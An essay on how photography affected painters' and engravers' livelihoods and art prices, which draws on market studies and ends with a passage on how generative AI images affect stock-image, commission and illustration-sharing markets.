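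In 1839 a periodical printed a letter saying that photography might cause Dutch painters "some alarm", since sunlight could now make a faithful picture in minutes. Yet Rooseboom found only one report of a painter whom photography had displaced. It dates from 1874 and concerns a recently deceased portraitist who had ended up on the edge of poverty. The writer blamed "his marriage, blessed with a pack of children, and secondly photography". Other artists complained of having too little work, but artists had made the same complaint before 1839.

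Rooseboom also found people who thought art was flourishing. The painter Jan Adam Kruseman said in 1846 that it had revived after languishing for a long time. He named several things holding it back, including public taste and the critics, but not photography. An anonymous writer said in 1855 that those who had predicted the death of art had been wrong. Some painters had always looked down on portraits and were glad to leave them to the camera. In 1910 the portraitist Jan Veth wrote that he was behind on promised paintings and hated to cancel any.

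Kruseman's remark is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that ordinary portrait painters kept their living. He made it eight years before the carte de visite, when photographs were still expensive, and he was talking about art in general. PetaPixel goes well beyond what he said by treating the remark as a sign that portrait painting itself had a resurgence.

Veth's case is better evidence, but it shows only that some people still wanted to be painted when they could have had any number of photographs. He made his career as a portraitist from the late 1880s, after photography was established, so he had no earlier customers to lose to it. According to Dordrechts Museum's *The Eye of Jan Veth*, he moved to the countryside hoping to be inspired to paint landscapes, but portrait commissions kept him away from home for longer and longer stretches. That one painter was busy in 1910 doesn't show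 how many painters made a living from portraits in 1840, or how many of them still did in 1870.

Rooseboom's best point is that painters were already complaining about a lack of work before 1839. If painters had always complained, we can't blame photography for the complaints that came later. But this also makes complaints a poor guide to whether things got worse, because we would expect to find them either way.

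The surviving evidence is also skewed toward successful painters. Families, museums and biographers keep their letters, but seldom those of a man who gave up painting at thirty-five and opened a shop. Rooseboom found that some artists took photographs for money when painting was slow, and Gershon counts this among the benefits of photography. It surely was a benefit for some of them, but a painter who could no longer live by painting would have left much the same record.

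At least one portraitist in England was doing very well when Le Secq made his remark. Richard Buckner began by painting miniatures at his family's house in Sussex, studied in Rome, and turned to large portraits in the 1840s. He won commissions from Queen Victoria and Prince Albert, and by the early 1860s he was reportedly earning more than £6,000 a year, over a hundred times what a London building labourer made. His move away from miniatures was well timed, though Orams and Simkin don't suggest that photography influenced it.

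Le Secq and Rooseboom may both be right. A few painters with famous sitters could have prospered while many more, who had painted shopkeepers and their wives for modest fees, got less and less work. The collapse of the miniature makes this reading more likely, since many of its buyers came from the same middling families. Two Dutch painters, one ruined and one overworked, are too few to confirm it. That would require counting the portrait painters in a city's directories every ten years and finding out what they charged.

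### The engravers' long reprieve

Reproductive engravers copied paintings by hand onto metal plates or wooden blocks, which publishers used to print copies for sale. One might expect photography to have ended this trade first, since it existed only to make copies.

Trevor Fawcett's *Graphic versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction* shows that engraving boomed in the 1840s and 1850s, with sales, output and fees all rising. The London dealer Ernest Gambart imported £20,000 worth of prints in 1845. Leading engravers could charge high fees, and Henriquel-Dupont spent six years on a single plate after a mural by Delaroche. By 1856 the Paris firm of Goupil was paying French engravers £100,000 a year. Rooseboom's *Grafiek naar vroege foto's, 1839-1870* points out that publishers also kept issuing large numbers of printed portraits, town views and news pictures, subjects that seem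 well suited to photography.

Photographs had several faults as copies of paintings. They faded. The uneven response to colour that darkened rosy cheeks could also turn a pale yellow robe dark and a deep blue one light. And a photograph couldn't go on a printing press. The French critic Philippe Burty noted in 1859 that an engraving was expensive to make but cheap to multiply, while a negative was cheap to make but every print from it took separate work with light and chemicals. In the early 1850s the *Art Journal*, a London magazine full of engravings, was selling about 25,000 copies a month. Putting one photograph in each copy would have meant making 25,000 separate prints and pasting them in.

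For a time, photographers relied on engravers. When a painting was too dark or too colourful to photograph well, they photographed an engraving of it instead. The Florentine firm of Alinari was still selling 365 pictures made this way in 1873. Engravers also began to have photographs printed onto their woodblocks, so they didn't have to draw the design first.

Photographers removed these obstacles one at a time. In 1858 Charles Thurston Thompson photographed Raphael's huge tapestry designs at Hampton Court, using an apparatus twelve feet long that ran on rails. The following year the South Kensington Museum was selling small photographs of works of art for fivepence. In 1864 Joseph Swan found a practical way to make prints that didn't fade, and Adolphe Braun's firm in Alsace bought the rights, spent £16,000 on equipment and eventually employed more than a hundred workmen. By 1868 the French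 line engravers, whose method was the slowest and most admired, had founded a society to save their art.

Goupil, which had sided with the engravers, began selling photographs of pictures. In November 1873 Vincent van Gogh, then a young employee at its London branch, reported that they were selling at about a hundred a day. New dyes in the 1880s made photographic plates more sensitive to green and yellow. Later that decade printers took up the half-tone screen, which breaks a photograph into tiny dots so that a press can print it in ink. The screen removed the engravers' advantage in long print runs, and by about 1900 the engraving trade was close to extinction. Fawcett reckons that the faults of early photography had given the trade an extra fifty years.

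The decline took so long that most engravers working in 1839 escaped it. One who was twenty-one that year would have been nearly seventy when half-tones became common. The people who lost their living had mostly trained in the 1860s and 1870s, when photography was already familiar and engraving still looked like a decent career. An engraver who was twenty-one in 1875 was only forty-six in 1900.

Experts gave these younger engravers little warning. In 1880 the French print scholar Georges Duplessis wrote that engraving had survived lithography and would triumph even more easily over photography. Unlike Delaroche's supposed outburst, which exaggerated the threat from photography, this prediction is on record and underestimated the threat.

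### Why accuracy mattered more than before

Customers' tastes also changed. A traditional engraver interpreted the work he copied. He might soften a face or tidy a damaged fresco, and buyers valued his skill in its own right. From the 1840s critics increasingly wanted an exact record. In 1863 the Arundel Society, which published prints of Italian wall paintings, decided that its copyists must stop repairing the paintings' damage in their copies. Two years later a writer in the *Gazette des Beaux-Arts* thought it obvious that a reader studying a work would choose a print by the first photographer on the corner over the finest engraving.

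Part of this change began before photographs of paintings were good, so the camera can't have caused all of it. But once people had seen an exact copy, they noticed what the engraver had altered. In terms of the worked example, *q* rose partly because the machine's output improved and partly because buyers cared more about what the machine did well.

The most skilled wood-engravers responded as the miniaturists had. In a discussion that *Harper's Magazine* published in about 1880, several American engravers agreed that their own style should not show in the print. One wanted prints to show more of the painter's brush marks and fewer of the engraver's tool marks. Another aimed at perfect objectivity. They were extraordinarily accurate, but they had chosen to compete on accuracy with a process that was cheaper, faster and still improving.

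People who copied paintings in oils kept their trade longer than engravers did. From the middle of the century they crowded the galleries of Europe, and an 1879 account of the National Gallery in London claimed that most of the copyists there earned their yearly income from the work. Visitors to Florence had to book months ahead to copy the most popular Titian or Raphael. Unlike an engraver's customers, an oil copyist's customers wanted a copy in colour and on canvas, which photographers could not yet supply except by paying someone to paint over a print.

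Photography threatened a trade when its buyers wanted little beyond accuracy, but how soon depended on what else the product had to do. The miniaturist's customers wanted one small likeness to keep in a case, which a photographer could make by the early 1840s. Magazine publishers wanted tens of thousands of copies in printer's ink, and photography could not provide those until the 1880s.

### Work in the new trade

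Photography created jobs for people who could draw and paint. Lester writes that many miniaturists had to make a living by tinting photographs. A surviving contract shows that this work was already organised by September 1853, when Alfred Reindel, a German who coloured photographs for a living in London, hired twenty-one-year-old Anton Schell from Frankfurt to "retouch and perfect" portraits. Reindel paid Schell's fare and bound him for five years, later extended to eight, but Schell seems to have left early. By about 1861 he had his own photographic studio in London. By the late 1870s he was calling himself a portrait painter, and in 1894, as miniatures were coming back into fashion, he exhibited one at the Royal Academy.

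Others opened studios without giving up painting. Edwin Dalton Smith had been a botanical illustrator before he became a miniaturist in about 1830. In 1857, in his late fifties, he added a photographic studio in Old Bond Street to supplement his income. The miniaturist Henry Collen also became a photographer in London, and the American miniaturist Henry Colton Shumway turned to hand-coloured daguerreotypes. RKD Studies' *The Eternal Studio* describes a history painter in Rome named Kleyn, who used a camera alongside his drawing and painting. Most of his known photographs, according to the same study, are copies of works of art, many from a princess's collection, so he was doing work that engravers also did.

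Several of the best-known Victorian photographers had been painters. *Creative Photography* says that such people found it easier to make a living from photography than from painting. William Lake Price had been a watercolourist. Oscar Rejlander had painted portraits and copied Old Masters, two kinds of work that photographers were taking over. In 1857 he combined more than thirty negatives into a single moral allegory, and Queen Victoria bought a print. Less than two years later he wrote that he was tired of making such pictures for the public, because they brought neither gain nor honour. He made his living from commercial portraits, as did Henry Peach Robinson, another former painter, who sold standardised cartes de visite and composed elaborate scenes for exhibitions.

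These men are in the histories because they succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted how many displaced painters found work in photography, or compared their earnings before and after. The new jobs suited miniaturists far better than line engravers. A miniaturist already knew how to pose a sitter and colour a face, and could learn to use a camera or leave that to a partner. A line engraver had spent years learning to reproduce paintings as patterns of cut lines, a skill photographers had little use for.

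In some families the move from painting to photography took a generation. Charles Jones Basebe, a miniaturist who had painted Prince Albert, exhibited from 1835 to 1879 and seems never to have opened a photography studio. When he died in 1880, he left his wife less than £300. They had at least nine children. The eldest son became a portrait painter, and four of his brothers worked as photographers at some point. Their mother lived for another twenty-five years, and her sons supported her.

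## Why did paintings stay valuable, and how did photographs become worth collecting?

Photographers took most of the business in small portraits away from painters and, by 1900, had taken the business in copies away from engravers. Yet the highest prices paid for pictures are still for paintings. According to the usual story, this is partly because photography pushed painters away from exact likeness, towards Impressionism and eventually abstraction.

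The argument contains one claim about why painters changed their style and another about why buyers came to pay so much for the resulting paintings. The claim about buyers is easier to test because dealers and auctioneers kept accounts.

### Did the camera free the painters?

Painters looked at photographs. In a handout, the National Gallery of Art in Washington connects Camille Pissarro's street scene *Boulevard des Italiens, Morning, Sunlight* (1897) with the traces that moving things left on a photograph during the exposure. This reading is reasonable, but it has Pissarro imitating the camera, while the usual account says painters moved away from photographic effects. If both similarity to photographs and difference from them count as signs of influence, no painting could be evidence against the theory.

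Collectors still paid the most for painted accuracy in the great years of the carte de visite, when a clerk could own an exact photographic likeness. Etro, Marchesi and Stepanova (2019), in *Liberalizing Art*, estimated what each artist's work sold for from 1859 to 1880, compared with a similar picture by the landscape painter Corot. Ernest Meissonier, who was famous for tiny, minutely detailed scenes, ranked highest at about seven times Corot's price. Renoir ranked lowest at about a fortieth of it.

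Prices for the work of medal-winning painters started to fall after 1880. That timing would fit the usual story if photographs took until the 1880s to become commonplace and taste changed only then. But the government also changed the rules of the Paris art market at that time.

### The end of the state's Salon

For two centuries French governments had controlled the Salon, the huge Paris exhibition where painters made their names. A jury chose the pictures, favouring large historical subjects in a polished style, though past medal winners could exhibit without its approval. In 1863 the jury rejected more than two-thirds of the works submitted, and Napoleon III had to open a separate show for the rejects.

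Few buyers would risk buying from a painter the Salon jury had rejected. Renoir told the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel that Paris had "scarcely fifteen art lovers capable of liking a painting without the Salon's approval", and eighty thousand who wouldn't buy an inch of canvas without it. The Impressionists organised their own exhibition in 1874 and an auction in 1875, where 72 works averaged 150 francs. At a sale in 1878, one Pissarro sold for 7 francs. Durand-Ruel recalled that even the finest works by Monet, Sisley, Renoir and Pissarro then averaged 80 francs, the price of four dozen of Disdéri's cartes around 1860. The most expensive academic paintings were reselling for more than 100,000 francs.

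In 1879 Republicans who disliked state monopolies won control of the government, and at the end of 1880 they handed the Salon to the artists. Rival exhibitions soon opened, including one in 1884 with no jury. Paris galleries put on 35 one-person shows in the 1870s, 88 in the 1880s and 300 in the 1890s. Durand-Ruel bought Impressionist pictures in bulk, sometimes with borrowed money, and paid some of the painters monthly for the exclusive right to sell their work.

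To measure the effect of the reform, Etro and colleagues collected data on about 20,000 sales between 1859 and 1900 from dealers' books, auction records and museum archives. They first checked that showing at the Salon had affected prices. Before 1880, each additional picture an Impressionist had accepted at an average Salon raised the price of that painter's other work by about 28 percent over the following year. An additional picture made no significant difference for painters who had won major medals, called "insiders" in the study, presumably because buyers already knew them.

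The main test is a *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period:

effect = (Impressionists after 1880 − Impressionists before) − (insiders after 1880 − insiders before)

Each term is an average of the logarithm of price, adjusted for the picture's size and subject, the artist and the buyer. Subtracting the insiders' change removes the effect of anything that moved all prices together, such as a boom. The result was 1.4, and since e^1.4 is about 4, Impressionist prices roughly quadrupled relative to the insiders'. In the simplest version of the calculation, an Impressionist picture went from about a twentieth of an insider's price to about a quarter.

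Some art historians attribute the rise to American buyers, who discovered the Impressionists after an exhibition in New York in 1886. Counting only sales within Paris reduces the relative rise from about 300 percent to about 140 percent, so foreign demand probably explains only part of it. The economists also reran the Paris figures as though the reform had happened in other years. They found no significant effect for 1874, the year of the first Impressionist exhibition, and the effect first became significant around 1880. Photographs had been spreading gradually for forty years, so they seem unlikely to have caused a sudden change then.

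The study doesn't measure photography, so it doesn't rule it out. If exact photographs slowly made polished painting look dull and loose painting look fresh, the estimate would include some of that shift. The economists concede that taste might have changed at the same time as the rules. They also found later jumps in Impressionist prices in 1891 and 1895, when dealers and foreign collectors were both more active.

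A more serious problem is that the eleven painters in the "Impressionist" group, including Manet, Cézanne and van Gogh, are there because they later became famous. An outsider who exhibited at the new salons for ten years and sold nothing is left out, which raises the group's average. The fourfold rise therefore describes only painters who succeeded, and open exhibitions probably had a much smaller effect on an ordinary painter's prices.

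### Trains, paint tubes and portraits

*Modernization and rural imagery at the Paris Salon* (Greenwald, 2019) analysed more than 140,000 works that artists showed in Paris during the nineteenth century. It found that the output of landscapes and rural scenes depended most on whether artists could get to the countryside regularly, which artists' colonies and cheap trains from Paris made possible. Art historians had often explained such pictures as a response to the growth of cities and industry. Greenwald's later book, *Painting by Numbers* (2021), found no support for the idea that industrialisation made artists paint more rural scenes, and no significant effect from the growth of towns.

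Greenwald's result is a reason to be cautious about the story of the camera, which also credits a great modern change with changing painting because the connection seems obvious. Etro and colleagues point to the tin paint tube, which the American painter John Goffe Rand patented in 1841 and which let artists paint in oils entirely outdoors. For a landscape painter, paint tubes and train travel may well have mattered more than photography. Greenwald's data can't settle the question of style, though, because her subject categories come from titles. A Monet of the Seine and a conventional view of the same bend are counted alike.

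The same records show that people kept commissioning painted portraits. In *The Changing Faces of the Paris Salon*, Greenwald and Oosterlinck found that portraits made up an average of 27 percent of the paintings between 1740 and 1881, and around 40 percent from 1800 to 1848. In 1859, when the carte de visite was already on sale, Alexandre Dumas complained that portraits cluttered the Salon even though the jury had refused hundreds more. Greenwald and Oosterlinck argue that choosing oil paint over a photograph was a clear sign of wealth, and that sitters, especially women, also wore fashionable clothes to show their taste. This supports the idea that some families paid for a painting because a clerk could not afford one, although it doesn't show how much extra they paid.

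However, these portraits have little to do with the high prices of paintings today. A portrait may mean a great deal to the sitter's family, but hardly anyone else wants it unless the painter or the sitter is famous. Between the 1850s and 1900, portraits made up under 6 percent of the stock of Goupil, the leading Paris dealer. Their share at the Salon was about five times as high. Collectors mostly bought and resold landscapes and scenes of daily life. Paintings kept their value partly because photographers did not replace the kinds of paintings that collectors traded.

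Photography probably had some influence on how painters composed their pictures, and perhaps helped make plain accuracy less impressive over the decades. It seems to have contributed little to the rise in Impressionist prices, which the opening of the exhibitions and the work of dealers explain better. Its role in abstraction is harder to judge. Abstract painting appeared about seventy years after the daguerreotype, and Etro and colleagues suggest that the radical art of the early twentieth century may owe something to dealers who could invest in risky work. Painters who still needed a jury's approval might not have dared to try abstraction, even if they had seen just as many photographs.

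### What an original has that a copy lacks

The best-known account of why an original matters is Walter Benjamin's essay *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, written in the mid-1930s. An original painting exists in one place and has a history. It has aged, changed owners and hung in particular rooms, and Benjamin thought it had authority because it was the object that had been through all this. He called this authority, and the sense of distance that comes with it, *aura*. He believed that aura withers when copies bring a picture to everyone, but he didn't think this was entirely a loss, since it might free art from ritual and tradition. He thought photographs had no original, because a photographer can make any number of prints from one negative, so "to ask for the 'authentic' print makes no sense."

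Buyers do seem to pay for an object's history, though Benjamin was not writing about prices. In November 2025 Gustav Klimt's *Portrait of Elisabeth Lederer* sold for $236.4 million. According to Artprice's *The Art Market in 2025*, Klimt's patrons, the Lederers, commissioned it, the Nazis seized it, the family got it back after the war, and a celebrated New York collector then owned it for forty years. A fire in 1945 destroyed the family's other Klimts. Another late Klimt portrait, of a Miss Lieser, had sold for $41 million a year and a half earlier. Artprice attributes much of the difference to provenance, especially whether anyone suspected that a picture had been looted. The paintings also differ in quality and sold in different cities, so the comparison can't isolate how much buyers paid for history.

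It is less clear that copies make buyers want the original less. Goupil sold photographs of pictures alongside original paintings by academic artists, so the firm evidently didn't expect the copies to reduce demand for the originals. In the terms of the worked example, a print was a poor substitute for the painting, and it may have raised what people would pay for the painting by making them aware of it. Benjamin partly recognized this, remarking in a note that a medieval Madonna became "authentic" only over the centuries after it was made.

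The British critic John Berger took the point further in *Ways of Seeing* (1972), where he argued that a famous painting had become, above all, the original of a reproduction. In one of his examples, a Leonardo drawing in London's National Gallery was known mainly to scholars until an American offered £2.5 million for it. The offer made it famous, and visitors then bought more reproductions of it than of any other picture in the gallery. A high price can therefore create demand for copies, and publishers choose pictures that are already famous, so the fact that the most copied paintings are expensive doesn't show that copying made them so.

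An unknown painter may not benefit in the same way. A reproduction can lead people to the original only if they know who made it and want to own it. A stock illustration may appear in a thousand brochures without making anyone curious about the original drawing.

### How photographers made scarcity

Unlike painters, photographers could supply a good picture to anyone who wanted it, and collectors had little reason to pay much for something the photographer could print again next week. A daguerreotype was unique, but that alone didn't make it expensive, since most daguerreotypes, like most painted portraits, show people who are now forgotten.

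The Pictorialists, photographers of about 1885 to 1915 who wanted recognition as artists, worked on their prints by hand. Edward Steichen photographed New York's Flatiron Building in 1904. For the best-known versions, he made a platinum print, brushed pigment in a light-sensitive gum over it, exposed it again under the negative and washed away part of the colour. Each print came out differently, so the negative no longer guaranteed identical pictures. ExpertPhotography's *Most Expensive Photographs* records that one of these prints, made in 1905, sold for $11.84 million in November 2022.

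Collectors later came to prefer the *vintage print*, which the photographer made, or had made, soon after taking the picture. It may look much like a print made forty years later, but nobody can make another one now, and the photographer may have developed it personally. Vintage prints have what Benjamin called aura, although he had thought the idea made no sense in photography. Collectors still wanted authentic prints, and dealers readily defined which ones counted.

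Museums helped get the definition accepted. The Museum of Modern Art in New York set up a photography department in 1940, and in 1984 the Getty Museum in California bought several large private collections at once. When a museum buys a vintage print, it vouches for the photographer and usually takes the print off the market permanently. Pompe, who studied photographs as investments, writes that the market for collectible photographs boomed in the 1980s. In October 1993 a vintage Alfred Stieglitz print of Georgia O'Keeffe's hands sold for $398,500, twice the previous record, set five months earlier by a Man Ray photograph.

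Living photographers can't rely on age to make their prints valuable, so they sell numbered editions. A print marked 4/10 is the fourth of ten, and the photographer promises not to make an eleventh. Swann Galleries' *Collecting Photos 101* notes that photographers have not always done this. The Practical Art World's *Editioned Prints and Photographs* (2011) gives 2 to 20 prints as the usual edition size and advises artists to keep editions small if they want their prices to rise.

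The more buyers trust a promise to limit an edition, the more it adds to the price. A photographer who has sold ten prints at $10,000 each may be tempted to sell another ten at $5,000, and buyers who expect this will pay less for the first ten. In 2012 the collector Jonathan Sobel sued the American photographer William Eggleston for issuing large new digital prints of images that Sobel owned as limited-edition dye transfers, an older kind of colour print. A federal court dismissed the case, treating the new prints as a separate edition. The older prints seem to have kept their value. In March 2025 a dye transfer of Eggleston's *Memphis (Tricycle)* sold for $420,000, a record for that image in that format, according to We Wealth's *The most expensive photographs sold in 2025*.

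### Does a smaller edition raise the price?

Dealers assume that smaller editions make works more valuable, but good measurements are hard to find. The Practical Art World compares two works by the Canadian artist Rodney Graham and finds that the one from the smaller edition is worth more, but notes that it is also larger. Most such comparisons have this problem because photographers often print their biggest pictures in the smallest editions, so a buyer may be paying for the size, the rarity or both.

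In *On the hedonic determinants of art photography prices*, Bakhouche related the auction prices of photographs to their characteristics, using a statistical model that accounted for 53 percent of the variation in price. Bakhouche emphasises the influence of where the sale took place, the stage of the photographer's career, and whether the auction house had published an estimate beforehand, but not edition size. An estimate can't make a photograph better, and it may simply mark works that the auction house already thought important.

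Prices also depend heavily on things other than edition size. In 2020 Swann sold a portrait by the South African photographer Pieter Hugo, number four in an edition of ten, for $6,760. In 2025 Bonhams sold a photographic work by the American artist Barbara Kruger, also number four of ten, for $75,400, about eleven times as much. A tiny edition doesn't guarantee that a work will hold its value, either. The Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan made his floating Pinocchio, *Daddy Daddy*, in an edition of three plus two artist's proofs. According to Artprice, it sold for $2.5 million in 2012, $1.2 million in 2020 and $580,500 in 2025. A small edition probably raises the price of work that many people already want, but it can't create that demand.

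### What paintings and photographs sell for now

| Work | Medium | Year of sale | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo da Vinci, *Salvator Mundi* | Painting | 2017 | $450.3 million |
| Gustav Klimt, *Portrait of Elisabeth Lederer* | Painting | 2025 | $236.4 million |
| Georges Seurat, *Les Poseuses* (small version) | Painting | 2022 | $149.2 million |
| Man Ray, *Le Violon d'Ingres* | Photograph | 2022 | $12.4 million |
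| Edward Steichen, *The Flatiron* | Photograph | 2022 | $11.8 million |
| William Eggleston, *Los Alamos* (101 prints) | Photographs | 2025 | $1.9 million |
| Alfred Stieglitz, *Hands with Thimble* | Photograph | 1993 | $0.4 million |

Guinness World Records' *Most expensive photograph sold at auction* lists the Man Ray, a nude with the sound holes of a violin on her back. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Ray's Iconic Portrait of Kiki de Montparnasse* reports that it sold for far more than Christie's estimate, which started at $5 million. The record for a photograph rose about thirtyfold between 1993 and 2022, before inflation, but the record for a painting is still 36 times higher. The Seurat and the Steichen are a closer comparison because Christie's sold both in New York on the same day, and the Seurat, a painting, sold for nearly thirteen times as much.

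Comparing single objects is a little unfair to photographs. If each of the ten prints in the Kruger edition were worth $75,400, the image would be worth $754,000 altogether, although selling all ten at once would surely bring in less. The gap between paintings and photographs remains large across the whole market. *The Art Basel and UBS Art Market Report 2026* (McAndrew, 2026) found that paintings and sculptures made up 87 percent of the value of auctioned works that sold for over $1 million in 2025. Photographs do better at lower prices. Among works that sold for less than $50,000, prints and photographs together made up just under 19 percent of the value, compared with 44 percent for paintings. But works in that price range brought in only 15 percent of the auction market's money, so prints and photographs at those prices accounted for less than 3 percent of the total.

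An ordinary specialist sale gives a better idea of the photography market than record prices do. In April 2026 a photographs auction at Phillips (2026) took $5 million in total, and the Klimt had sold for 47 times that amount. A print of Sebastião Salgado's *Gold Mine* sold for $129,000, and a work by the Italian photographer Nino Migliori sold for $24,510, a record for him.

### Who gets the money

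Record prices for paintings are just as misleading about painters. Artprice counted 867,150 artworks of all kinds sold at auction in 2025, for a total of $11.11 billion. The average price was about $12,800, but more than 90 percent of the works sold for less than $10,000 and roughly 60 percent for less than $1,000. A third of the works offered did not sell. Ten artists, including Picasso, Monet and Warhol, accounted for 17 percent of the total.

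All ten artists are dead, and auction money goes mainly to whoever owns the picture. The Salon jury rejected Manet's *Déjeuner sur l'herbe* in 1863, and it sold for 55,000 francs in 1900, 17 years after he died. A collector bought Frida Kahlo's self-portrait *El sueño (La cama)* for $51,000 in 1980, 26 years after she died. It sold for $54.7 million in November 2025, the highest auction price for any work by a woman. High prices for dead artists may encourage people to buy from living ones, but they don't show what living painters earn.

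The 2025 auction sales also don't show what a typical painter earned while photography was spreading, because the auction houses were selling what later generations had chosen to keep. Greenwald and Oosterlinck counted about 136,000 paintings shown at the Salon between 1740 and 1881. In most years, a jury had to accept a painting before it could be shown. Most of these paintings are not in public collections today, and many seem not to have survived.

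## Do generated images replace images made by people?

Nobody can now count the sales that ordinary portrait painters lost to photographers, because hardly anyone recorded them. Online picture markets keep far better records, including when a picture was posted, who posted it and sometimes whether anybody bought it. Several sites also require artists to declare whether they used AI. Economists can use this information to estimate how many generated pictures replaced work made without AI, and how many went to people who would otherwise have gone without a picture.

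### Stock images

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures to people such as a journalist writing about petrol prices or a business printing a pamphlet. In December 2022 one of the largest announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. Because of copyright worries, it kept AI out of its "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news. Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) gives the latest estimates of the effects, from research by Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles. In the categories where the site allowed AI, artists produced 136 percent more images and total sales rose by 82 percent. But sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent, and the number of artists making them fell by 29 percent.

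To separate the effect of AI from other changes on the site, the two economists used difference-in-differences, the method that Etro and colleagues applied to Impressionist prices. Goldberg and Lam (2025) collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms for *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, the first full version of the study, and treated each term as a small market. Of these terms, 395 were brands such as Tesla or Starbucks, where the pictures were mostly editorial and the ban on AI applied. The rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball". Any change in the ordinary markets beyond the change in the brand markets should be the effect of AI, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved together, as they had before the announcement.

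The comparison could still overstate the fall in the ordinary markets if photographers who gave up on tennis balls started photographing coffee shops, because production in the brand markets would then rise. Goldberg and Lam checked this by giving more weight to brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the ordinary markets, and got similar results.

| Estimated change where the site admitted AI | 2025 version | May 2026 version |
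|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) gives lower figures for the 2025 version, with production up 78 percent and sales up 39 percent. These figures are changes in logarithms, which understate large increases. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.

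If a market would otherwise have sold 100 images, the 2026 estimates imply that it sold roughly 182, of which 72 came from artists working without AI and 110 from AI. About a quarter of the AI images (28 of the 110) replaced other images, and the rest were additional sales. The 2025 estimates put the share that replaced other images at two-fifths.

That share is very uncertain. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so in 2025 they assumed that any sale came in the month the image went up. When they instead spread sales over later months, in line with a smaller sample, total sales rose by only 13 percent and sales of non-AI images fell by 34 percent, which would mean that nearly three-quarters of AI sales replaced sales of non-AI images. Goldberg and Lam call the two sets of results similar, which is fair for the loss to artists working without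 AI but not for the growth of the market.

The study can't show whether AI makes pictures cheaper, because this site charges the same for every image. Customers buy a monthly subscription, and the artist gets 33 percent of the net price per image, or about $1 if the plan costs $30 for ten. Neither photographers nor people selling generated pictures can lower their prices to win customers. In the first section's worked example, a machine-made portrait cost a twelfth as much, so people bought it even though they thought it was much worse. On this site the prices are equal, so a buyer who picks a generated image presumably likes it at least as well as anything else the search turned up, which means *q* is at least 1 for that purchase.

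Nor did customers necessarily spend 82 percent more. Some may just have used more of the images that their subscriptions already covered.

Because royalties are fixed, a 28 percent fall in sales should cost artists roughly 28 percent of what they would have earned from new non-AI images. The number of artists making such images fell by 29 percent, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. But the remaining artists probably lost sales too. Goldberg and Lam think mainly weaker artists left, which would mean that those who stayed used to sell more than the average. The 29 percent also includes anyone who switched entirely to AI, not only people who gave up making pictures.

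To compare the pictures, the economists used software that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. In 2025 they emphasised that AI had made the selection more varied. In 2026 they reported that AI images resemble one another, which may limit their value, and that artists working without AI had moved into niches. Miniaturists, by contrast, had made their paintings look more like photographs.

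It isn't clear how safe niche markets are. The 2025 version warned that small markets were particularly at risk, but its estimates are mixed. Sales of non-AI images fell by about 23 percent in the smaller half of the markets and 38 percent in the larger half, but a new non-AI image's chance of selling fell further in the small markets. Pictures of people may be harder to generate because sellers need a signed release from anyone whose likeness they use. Fewer non-AI artists left the markets for these pictures, yet sales of non-AI images there still fell by about a third.

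### Commissions after a leak

On 3 October 2022, an American service called NovelAI began selling software that drew anime-style pictures on request. Three days later, hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download and run it for free. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used the leak as a *natural experiment*, an unplanned event that changes conditions for some people but not others, as an experimenter might. China then had no image generator of its own, and people there could not easily use foreign ones, so the leak suddenly brought the technology into the country.

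The researchers collected about 197,000 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers describe the picture they want, post a budget and choose among artists who offer to draw it. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-length drawings of a standing character, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the software was unlikely to do well. Relative to wallpapers, the average price of a tachie fell by about 47 percent, the number of orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76 percent. The paper reports these changes as 64, 121 and 56 percent, again treating changes in logarithms as percentages.

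This looks much more like photography in Marseille, where cheap portraits brought in more money than expensive ones had. Most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for their own use. They placed about 130 more orders a week, while commercial orders rose by 37. The average price of commercial orders fell by only about 9 percent.

The "price" here is the lower end of a customer's posted budget, which may not be what the artist received. The average also falls when more people with small budgets join, even if every artist keeps charging the same for the same drawing. Some of the 47 percent must come from this, though it's hard to say how much. Only about a third of the orders on the site were completed, but the pattern also holds for those orders, where tachie revenue roughly doubled.

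Free software led people to hire more artists. Newcomers hadn't taken over, since artists who had joined before the leak received 97 percent of the completed orders after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers wanted repeated small changes, which the software could not make without an artist. Some artists may have generated a draft and finished it by hand, as former miniaturists had coloured photographs, in which case part of the extra revenue went to people working with AI. The order records don't show who used it.

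Even the artists' gain is hard to judge. They got three times as many orders but earned less than twice as much, which is worthwhile only if each order takes much less time, and the study has no data on hours worked.

This is early evidence from a single site, and the data stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. They also compare only one kind of picture with one other. If a popular new game had made people want tachie that autumn, the extra orders would have been counted as an effect of the leak, and the paper's tiny margins of error don't account for that possibility. By contrast, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews earlier research, reports declines in other freelance markets. Job posts for image creation fell by 17 percent, and freelancers in artistic work, including some of the best, lost both jobs and earnings. Customers also probably need artists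 less for small changes than they did in 2022. By March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could redraw a customer's own picture in another style.

### Fewer bookmarks on Pixiv

NovelAI's release also affected Pixiv, a Japanese site where more than 100 million registered users share anime and manga art. Viewing the pictures is free, but artists use the site to find people who will pay for subscriptions, commissions or printed books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted there before the release.

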